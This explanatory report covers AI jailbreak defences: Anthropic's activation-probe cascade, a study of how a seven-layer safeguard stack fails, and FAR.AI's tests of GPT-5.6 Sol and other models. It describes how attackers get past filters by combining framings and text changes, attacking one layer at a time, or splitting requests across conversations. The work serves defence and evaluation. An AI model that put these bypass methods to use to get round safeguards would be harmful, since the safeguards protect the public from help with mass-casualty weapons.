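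They then paid people to attack the old and new designs with eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to at least six of the eight, by the half-score standard. Testers found 13 such attacks on the separate filters in 695,000 queries (about 19 per million) and 2 on the exchange classifier in 226,000 (about 9 per million). Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took 27 hours on average to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

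The exchange classifier's low count could be chance, though. If both designs had been equally easy to break, and the 15 attacks had fallen at random among the queries, it would have had two or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. The difference in hours also favors the exchange classifier, but it depends on one attack. The argument about missing information supports the exchange classifier better than this experiment does.

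The new design also used 50% more compute than the old one, because a larger model now had to read the replies. Anthropic had already called the old design's overhead a problem, so it needed a way to get the same protection with less compute.

### The probe, its formula and its training

The cheapest classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tried is a linear activation probe. For each token *t*, it computes

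z_t = W · ψ_t + b, and p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t)).

ψ_t is the list of activations, W the list of learned weights, and b a learned constant. The raw score z_t, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ turns it into a probability, so that a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. The researchers joined the activations from every layer of the model into one list. On their test data, this let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that used fewer layers did worse.

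A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, since one odd word can produce a high score. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens each have a logit of −4 and the next has a logit of 6. That last token alone would give a probability of 99.8%, but the average over all 16 is (15 × −4 + 6) / 16 = −3.4, which gives about 3%, so the reply continues. If all 16 tokens had a logit of 2, the average would be 2 and the probability 88%. Much shorter and much longer windows both worked less well.

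In live use, the probe instead keeps a running average. At each step, it combines the old average with the new logit, using fixed weights that add up to 1. This smooths the scores in much the same way but requires storing only one number instead of the last 16.

The other change concerns the problem that the 2025 output classifier had, one label for a whole exchange. Imagine two conversations that open with the same paragraph, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. If training counted every token equally, it would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, although nothing there is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the error at each token a weight:

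w_t = e^(z̄_t) / (sum of e^(z̄_s) over all scored tokens s)

For example, in a harmful exchange with three scored tokens whose smoothed logits are −3, −3 and 2, the first two together get 1.3% of the weight and the last gets 98.7%. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives a confident false alarm nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. This helps users because one alarm can end a reply.

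Both changes made a difference. Probes trained without either let through the most attacks, and probes trained with both let through the fewest.

The researchers evaluated the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by testers whose work had never appeared in the training data. With every classifier set to the same refusal rate, the probe missed fewer attacks than a small language model and almost matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times the small model's size. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than either of them did, and scientists are the users a weapons filter is most likely to inconvenience.

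There are other reasons not to use a probe alone. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), probes are known to be less accurate than classifiers built from language models, especially where legitimate defence and attack look alike. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested only up to 20,000 tokens, close to the average input length in Anthropic's 2025 sample, so some real conversations are longer than any they tested. A probe also failed under attack in an academic test of a seven-layer stack, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its text.

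### Why a cascade costs so little

In a cascade, the first classifier uses little compute and only selects which exchanges go on to a second classifier that uses more. Because the first classifier doesn't block exchanges itself, its false alarms use extra compute but don't withhold answers, so its threshold for flagging an exchange can be low.

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed it about 10% of traffic. In the final system, a probe replaces the smaller model and passes on about 5.5%.

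If the first check uses c₁ units of compute per exchange, the larger classifier uses c₂, and the system escalates a fraction *f* of exchanges to the larger classifier, then the average compute per exchange is c₁ + *f* × c₂. The table assumes a million exchanges and sets the larger classifier's compute at one unit per exchange. For the probe, it uses the ratio of about 1 to 21,000 from the open-model example.

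| Arrangement | Cost of the cheap check | Cost of the larger classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier on everything | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Small language model, 10% escalated | 333,000 | 100,000 | 433,000 |
| Probe, 5.5% escalated | about 50 | 55,000 | about 55,050 |

When a small language model does the first check, it accounts for most of the cost because it has to read everything. A probe in its place costs almost nothing, so the total depends on how much traffic the probe escalates to the larger classifier. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the total is about an eighteenth of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything, and an eighth of the cost of the cascade without a probe. If the probe escalated 10%, the total would nearly double.

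The final system refuses about 0.05% of queries, so it lets roughly 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges continue. A user whose harmless question gets a high score from the probe will usually still get an answer.

For an escalated exchange, the system doesn't simply accept the larger classifier's verdict. It combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, or a 31% probability that the exchange is harmful. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, or 77%. An exchange that the probe scores as clearly harmful can therefore keep a high combined score even when the classifier scores it as somewhat harmless.

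Averaging two classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. When the researchers ranked attacks by score, the probe and the language-model classifier agreed less than two language-model classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier also stopped many more attacks than combining two language-model classifiers. This kind of second check is more promising than GuardrailAgent's, where both stages looked for resemblance to old attacks. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same data they reported results on. This inflates the results, but probably only slightly, since equal weights did almost as well.

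As with Jev, an attack that scores low on the first check never reaches the second, so only the model's own refusal training can stop it.

### Forty times cheaper, and how much safer

Cunningham and colleagues, in the published version of their paper, say that the final system needs 40 times less computing than the baseline exchange classifier. They also report that the cascade without a probe needs 5.4 times less than the same baseline. Part of that saving came from the newer, more efficient large classifier, which by itself cut computing to a third. Adding the probe cut it by a further factor of about eight, and 5.4 × 8 is roughly 43, close to the reported 40.

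The paper compares four systems. Computing costs in the table are relative to the separate filters.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
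| Cascade with probe (final system) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computing is easy to believe because it follows arithmetically from escalating only some exchanges. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, which measured a different set of classifiers on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The separate filters in this comparison refused 0.073%, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate systems, so some of the saving in computing may have come from accepting more refusals, though the rate is still low.

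Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The tests don't clearly show how much safer this makes the final system. Testers found four attacks on the separate filters that worked on all eight questions, in 695,000 queries. At that rate, they would find about one in 198,000 queries, and would find none about a third of the time by luck. The evidence for exchange classifiers as a group is better. The three systems that use them had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters. If all the systems were equally easy to break, a count of 8 or lower would occur about 4% of the time.

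The conditions also changed between rounds, mostly in the attackers' favour. For the two cascades, Anthropic gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also replaced four of the eight questions, which could have made the task easier or harder.

A footnote in the paper raises a more serious doubt. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but expert testers outside the programme did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. So when paid testers find nothing, it shows that a universal jailbreak is hard for people like them to find in the time they were willing to spend, but not that none exists.

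Anthropic also ran all these tests itself. It chose the questions, set the standard for success and used its own language models as graders, and it sells the product that the filters protect. But it published how many failures each system had, including the footnote, which makes the results more useful than a bare success rate.

### What outsiders found later

The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, has tested the safeguards of several companies. According to Computer Weekly, it found a way around every system it examined, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Anthropic's own results show change in the same direction.

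On 17 February 2026, UK AISI reported that automated testing had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed the result and responded with new mitigations. UK AISI also recommended monitoring that covers many interactions at once. An exchange classifier reads only one conversation, so it can't provide this monitoring or stop attackers from splitting a harmful task across conversations.

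Anthropic still uses classifiers of this general kind, and not only for weapons. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) says the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. But because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin. It expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests, though fewer than the classifiers launched with Claude Fable 5 did.

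## A seven-layer stack tested for shared failures

Putting several filters around a model follows an old idea from accident research. James Reason compared the barriers that protect a hospital patient to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. A hazard reaches the patient only when the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this comparison to AI safety and argues for using several protections because no single technique guarantees enough safety.

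*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if layers fail independently, an attack's chance of getting through is the product of the layers' miss rates. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. The same text objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

The multiplication works only if one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. That may be a fair assumption for accidents, since *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's picture as opening and closing at random. But a person attempting a jailbreak searches for the place where the holes line up. The assumption has caused problems in software engineering even without an attacker. Some engineers had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote on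 each output, which improves reliability only if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested this in 1986. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that the assumption is untenable and that the real degree of dependence is hard to measure.

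Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure it for seven safeguards around a language model.

### How correlation changes the sum

Suppose two layers check the same prompt, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that they miss. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation ρ measures how much the two layers' mistakes overlap. It is 0 if the layers fail independently, 1 if they miss exactly the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

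If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks, then p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09. If the layers are independent, both miss the same attack 1% of the time. With ρ = 0.6, that rate rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Even with ρ = 0.1, it is 1.9%, nearly double the rate for independent layers.

A second layer still helps when its failures are correlated with the first layer's. Of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 100. A second layer with a correlation of 0.6 stops 36 of those, while an independent one would stop 90. Whether stopping 36 more attacks justifies adding the layer depends on what it costs to run and how many harmless prompts it blocks.

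Layers' failures can be correlated even if the layers work in completely different ways. Suppose half of all attacks are crude, and both layers stop all of them. The other half are subtle, and each layer independently misses 20% of those. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks. Both miss 4% of the subtle attacks (0.2 × 0.2), or 2% of all attacks, which is twice the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing that independently written programs can fail together just because some cases are harder than others.

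### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed object to attacking each layer separately and correlating which harmful requests get through, because an attacker who knows the defences will write a different prompt for each one. Suppose one wording of a request gets past filter A and another gets past filter B. The request has defeated both filters separately, but if each filter would block the wording that got past the other, neither wording gets through the pair.

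They therefore distinguish three quantities. Same-request overlap is the extent to which the same harmful requests can get past each layer when the attacker may write a new prompt every time. Same-prompt overlap is the extent to which two layers miss the same prompt, and it is the only quantity the formula describes. The whole-stack rate is how often an attacker succeeds against all the layers connected together, as a company would run them.

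Same-request overlap, same-prompt overlap and the whole-stack rate are not interchangeable. The contestant's two wordings produce same-request overlap but no same-prompt overlap. Neither kind of overlap predicts the whole-stack rate, because connected layers affect one another. A layer that adds an instruction or alters the prompt changes what later layers receive, and a prompt that gets past every layer at once may be much harder to find than separate prompts that each get past one layer. These quantities are easy to confuse. An earlier version of the study described defences as failing on the same inputs when the inputs had been different.

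### The safeguards, the targets and the control

The main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because if two layers hardly ever fail, whether they fail together can't be measured. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and year that refuses far more readily.

The researchers used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and ran each attack three times, which gives 300 attempts per safeguard. Most results come from a long automated search that tried a median of 720 prompts per request. The other attack used a language model to reword prompts based on the target's replies, and it tried a median of 24 per request. Both attacks adapted to the safeguard being tested.

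The table gives the results for Vicuna. Its last column shows what share of 100 harmless prompts got no answer. These prompts were written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | How it works | Success of long search | Success of rewording model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the target model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
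| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks odd-looking text, without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Scores activations from an early layer of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Scores activations from a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Alters characters in several copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of replies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
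| Guard model | Classifies prompts and replies by their meaning | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so two attacks will succeed on many of the same requests even without a safeguard. To measure this overlap, the researchers compared pairs of independent runs in which the long search attacked the undefended model. The three correlations were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. The correlation between two safeguards' failures would have to be clearly higher than that before anyone could attribute it to something the safeguards have in common.

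### What the layers shared

No pair clearly exceeded the control. Leaving out the guard model, the 15 pairs had same-request correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. Five were above 0.620, but by at most 0.026, and the control's three values span 0.094. Without the control, these correlations would suggest a large shared blind spot. When the researchers adjusted for how easily each request had succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

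This doesn't make the safeguards independent, since they failed on many of the same requests. But a designer can't tell from the experiment which combinations of safeguards account for those shared failures, and so couldn't use the 15 correlations to decide which two to combine. The guard model blocked almost everything the long search produced, which left too few failures to compare, so its low correlations with the others (all 0.110 or lower) don't show that it is the best safeguard to pair with another.

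Grading errors could obscure differences this small. When the automated grader judged the same response twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. One researcher also graded 618 responses, most of them difficult cases, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and counted more successes than the grader had. The conclusion holds with the researcher's labels, which lower the control to 0.594 and leave none of the 15 pairs above it.

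To measure same-prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts from the searches through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts, although that figure would normally mean they had identical weaknesses. The token-anomaly statistic blocked 7 of the 800, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786. Running the same prompts through the undefended model as well, as the researchers recommend, reveals which layers make no difference.

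A layer that is useless against one attack can be very effective against another. At the same threshold, the likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that leaves unnatural text in the prompt, but no fluent prompts.

The middle probe is more troubling because it passed the kind of test that developers often report. Given one ordinary harmful prompt and one harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher about 93% of the time, and it blocked 89 of 100 undisguised harmful requests. But it blocked none of 300 attack prompts. The early probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart (87%) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (64%), so it had largely learned to recognise topics. These results don't show that Anthropic's probe would fail in the same way, since that probe also scores replies and works alongside a language-model classifier.

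A high block rate can also make a layer look more useful than it is. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Only the guard model greatly reduced the long search's success rate, from 74% to 3%. It reduced the rewording model's success rate only from 22% with no safeguard to 19%. The rewording model made about a thirtieth as many tries as the long search, so extra tries can't explain why it did better against the guard model. The researchers' explanation is that the guard model classified the long search's prompts as jailbreak attempts but many of the reworded requests as harmless.

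The refusal prompt, by contrast, had no measurable effect on the long search but cut the rewording model's success from 22% to 7%, although more tries might have raised the 7%. A developer who tested only with the long search would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt, while one who tested only with the rewording model might have done the reverse. This difference between attacks is a better argument for layering than the correlations are, although the refusal prompt also turned away 39% of the harmless prompts.

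### The stack as a whole

With all seven layers connected, the long search succeeded on 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3% against the guard model alone. The difference is two successes in 300 attempts, which is too small to show whether the other six layers added any protection. So Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the stack without the guard model.

They first used the separate tests to estimate how often attacks would succeed against all six layers together, counting a request as successful only if it had got past every layer. The estimate was 47%, but when they attacked the six connected layers, 57% of attempts succeeded. The best single layer, the perturbation vote, let through 65% on its own, so the other five lowered the rate by about 7 percentage points instead of the expected 17. They also built four stacks of two layers each, and none did better than its stronger layer alone. On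 Llama-2, the estimated rate for the six layers was 1.3% and the actual rate was 6.3%.

The estimate makes the stack look safer than it is. The researchers attribute the shortfall to layers interfering with one another, but chance probably explains much of it. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%. By the same method, two safeguards that don't exist would therefore appear to stop 7% of attacks, because each run fails on some requests by chance. One two-layer stack fits this explanation well. It combined the likelihood filter with the token-anomaly statistic, which together blocked almost nothing, yet the estimated attack success rate was 65% and the actual rate was 72%.

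The evidence of interference between layers is stronger for harmless prompts, where no search is involved and chance has little effect. At least one of the seven layers refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts when tested alone, so the predicted refusal rate for the stack was 60%. The full stack refused 83% in all three runs, including 23 prompts that no single layer had refused. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change how the model answers, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, which came from a collection made to measure excessive caution.

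The matched harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would get far fewer refusals. The researchers had set the thresholds so that each adjustable filter blocked about 1% of a collection of general instructions. Even so, the stack without the guard model refused 82% of the matched harmless prompts, and 57% of attacks still succeeded.

### From two small models to production systems

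None of these percentages should be applied to a current commercial system, since they didn't carry over even from Vicuna to Llama-2. The long search succeeded on only about 15% of requests against the undefended Llama-2, and the three control correlations ranged from 0.171 to 0.504, too widely spread to serve as a baseline. After two runs, the control was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but the data no longer confirmed it after the third run.

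The study also differs from commercial practice in ways that helped its attackers and ways that limited them. Its attackers risked no account ban, and only one of its seven layers, the guard model, checked replies for harmful content. But real attackers can switch strategies, which neither program could, and spread a request over several prompts, which the study did not test.

Using a stronger model would not solve the basic problem, because researchers need failures to measure whether layers fail together. Anthropic's testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in its final system, and one failure is not enough to calculate a correlation between layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their kind of analysis is informative only where safeguards are weak.

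Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, report better results for layering, partly on newer models. In their main tests, a pair of input filters reduced attack success by 82% and a pair of output filters reduced it by 84%. All four together reduced it by 95%, while the quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by about 8%. If the two pairs had failed independently, about 3% of the original attack success would have remained (18% of 16%), rather than the observed 5%. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks, but it suggests that the pairs share some failures and that combining them still has a large benefit.

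The same four filters reduced attack success by 92% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small models from 2026. They also rejected 7% to 8% of harmless prompts in a test for excessive caution. But Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on models with no added defences. They accept that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular filter, which were the ones that succeeded in the seven-layer study.

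### Choosing and testing layers

Even if difficulty makes all layers fail together to some extent, a designer can avoid adding to the problem by choosing layers that respond to different evidence. The clearest numbers come from Yang's study of checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. One check used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in the text of an action, and the others used language models as judges. On 560 actions that a check should have blocked, the rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, about what we would expect if their failures were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected overlap was 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%.

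Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of cases that all the layers miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge was worth roughly a third of an independent layer. Across all the pairs, two judges came to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules with one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. Buying the second judge from a different company made little difference. A judge from DeepSeek, paired with each of the others, gave 1.3 to 1.4.

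A layer isn't useful just because it fails independently of the others. The same rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an area their writers had not covered. On another team's test set, the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

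A layer's score when tested alone is also a poor guide to what it will add to a stack. Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, which cut the rules' misses by a fifth, but the extension caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through. Developers should therefore measure a new layer by the attacks it stops that the existing layers miss, then test the assembled stack against more than one kind of attacker and on harmless prompts. They need to repeat the test whenever they reorder the layers, because that makes it a different system.

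The wording of the stack's refusals also matters, because a refusal that names the layer responsible lets an attacker work on one layer at a time. Similarly, a thief might need 1,000 tries to open a bicycle lock with three ten-digit dials, but at most 30 if each dial clicked at the right digit. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) have defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence.

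Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *How We Built a 100% Effective Multi-Layer Safety Filter* describes a commercial system that gives the same generic refusal whichever filter acted, so that attackers can't use the message to refine their prompts. No filter is likely to be 100% effective, and the post argues for generic refusals without measuring their effect, but they take almost no work to build. The developer can still privately record which layer acted, and will need that record to find out which layers are useful.

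## Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with different results

In mid-2026, two outside groups attacked the full set of safeguards around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tried 1,500 attacks fixed in advance and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, whose experts adapt their attacks to the safeguards' responses, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing. These results don't contradict each other, but either one alone would give readers the wrong idea of how safe the model was.

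### How FAR.AI built its attacks

FAR.AI published its results in July 2026 as the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares models by how hard their safeguards are to bypass. Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. These are 23 framings that carry the harmful request, 21 additions that support a framing, 17 changes to the form of the text and 6 follow-up messages. An attack has one framing, at most one change of form and any number of additions, which allows more than 100 million combinations.

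A program picked 1,000 of these combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 from blocks that usually work. Both sets covered the 23 framings about evenly. The red-teamer didn't tailor the attacks to any model, and the follow-up messages were the same whatever the model replied. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, which can work better against strong safeguards, because running them for every request would have cost too much.

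The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and the rest were simpler and had an obvious harmful purpose. When they sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 360 and Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, answered 15.

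Trying every attack on every request across four models would have taken more than 2 million prompts, so FAR.AI tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain. An attack first had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests and then on 12 of 24. The researchers tried the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of them (75%). The first stage took 240,000 prompts but removed most of the ineffective attacks. An attack that works on 10% of requests has about a 0.5% chance of passing the first stage, while one that works on 75% has about a 97% chance.

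A language model graded the replies. It counted a reply as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of a list of harmful details. FAR.AI compared the grader's verdicts with human ones on 600 replies. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the grader's misses were spread evenly, an attack would therefore have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold.

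### What the fixed attacks found

The table shows how many universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found, counting an attack once even if it was universal in several domains. The costs are for random search.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
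| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

An experienced red-teamer's guidance made attacks on the weaker models much more likely to be universal. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. But both kinds of attack succeeded most in the same domains, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two rankings. Random search was therefore a good way to find a model's weakest domains, but its results greatly understated how vulnerable the model was there.

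The results by domain suggest that separate filters help, but they don't prove it. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and biology was also the only domain in which all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the undisguised requests before the model replied. In the other domains, the systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked far fewer requests, and often none. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's system also blocked few requests about chemistry and explosives before the model replied, and random search still found no universal jailbreak in those domains.

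The biology results also call for caution because the grader missed a third of the real successes in that domain, so an attack that worked on every request might score only 67% and fall short of the threshold. Still, expert-guided attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, reached the threshold in biology ten times, so a good enough attack could pass. The grader's misses matter much less for OpenAI's models. FAR.AI's staff read 100 randomly chosen replies from GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no successful jailbreaks.

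A newer model doesn't always have better safeguards. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, an improvement on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. FAR.AI credits the strong results of Anthropic and OpenAI to more than a year of work on layered defences. Davies, the head of the UK institute's red team, similarly argues in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that resistance to jailbreaks comes from engineering investment rather than capability. Scores on capability tests accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097).

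These results are encouraging for only some companies. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, describes him as fairly pessimistic until recently about defences against this kind of misuse. But FAR.AI points out that an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can try another company's model, so strong safeguards on two models don't protect the public from misuse of the two with weak ones.

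### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, so the search cost about $3,700 in total. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 jailbreaks at $278 each come to about $5,000.

However, most attackers need only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea are less useful to them than ten different ideas. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who works through the combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. In simplified form, the estimate is

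cost = price per query × queries per attack × number of attacks tried.

The number of attacks tried depends on how common universal jailbreaks are, with a correction for near-duplicates, and the number of queries depends on how the attacker tests each attack. To be reasonably sure that an attack works on more than 75% of requests, the attacker needs to try it on 103 requests. This sample size gives an 80% chance of accepting an attack whose true success rate is 85%, and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one whose true rate is exactly 75%. A sensible attacker would try 8 requests first and continue only if at least half of them worked.

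Suppose a query costs 5 cents, one attack in ten passes the short test, and one in twenty is universal. The average attack then needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, and finding a universal jailbreak costs 20 × 17.5 × $0.05 = $17.50. Without the short test, it would cost 20 × 103 × $0.05 = $103.

The short test makes a similar difference in FAR.AI's own estimates. It cuts the median cost across the five domains from $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5. The choice of formula matters just as much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, but at $206 for an attacker who needs just one. None of the formulas includes the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which an ordinary attacker doesn't have. So the ranking is more reliable than the cost estimates. When FAR.AI varied its assumptions, the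 estimates changed a great deal but the order of the models stayed the same.

### What follows from finding nothing

FAR.AI couldn't calculate an average for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because that would mean dividing by zero. But the 1,000 failures are still evidence that fewer than 1% of possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. If the rate were 1%, 1,000 random picks would almost certainly have included at least one.

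If a share *p* of the combinations is universal and the picks are independent, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual practice is to rule out values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, so the share is probably below 0.3%. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes.

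At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have to try about 333 combinations on average to find one that works. At an invented price of $42 per test, the search would cost about $14,000. Finding nothing sets a minimum cost but no maximum, because a lower rate would make the search more expensive, and if no combination works, no amount of spending would succeed.

The minimum is an average, though. At a rate of 0.3%, about one in four attackers would succeed within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the money. The attempts also weren't fully independent, because they all used the same 67 blocks. If the 1,000 combinations amounted to only 100 independent attacks, the limit on *p* would be 3% instead of 0.3%, and the minimum number of tries would fall to about 33.

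The "over $14,000" is also a minimum, not the price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI gives the same minimum, $14,200, for both strong models in all five domains and for the two weak models in biology. Because the researchers found no successful attack in these cases, the figure reflects how many attacks they tried and what each one cost. It can't distinguish a safeguard that barely held from one that nobody could break. It also applies only to attacks made from these 67 blocks, so it places no limit on how soon an attacker who thinks of something new might succeed.

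### A minimum standard and how to meet it

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that none of these readily available attacks reliably gets a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing is meant to be more informative than passing, because it shows that a model is open to attacks other companies already stop. A model that passes may still be open to attacks the test left out. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

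FAR.AI makes five recommendations to help developers meet the standard, three of which concern monitoring. One is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, because a harmful plan may be readable there even if the answer is disguised. Users don't see this reasoning, so developers don't need to train the model to follow users' instructions about its style, which may make the reasoning harder to manipulate. The other two are to use activation probes and to add independent input and output filters that can interpret disguised text, structured data and text inside images.

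The fourth recommendation is to train models to put the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't switch off a safety rule by asking. The last is to test combinations of attacks, since a model that resists each technique alone may fail against several at once. Developers should also turn each jailbreak they find into a general test to run on later models.

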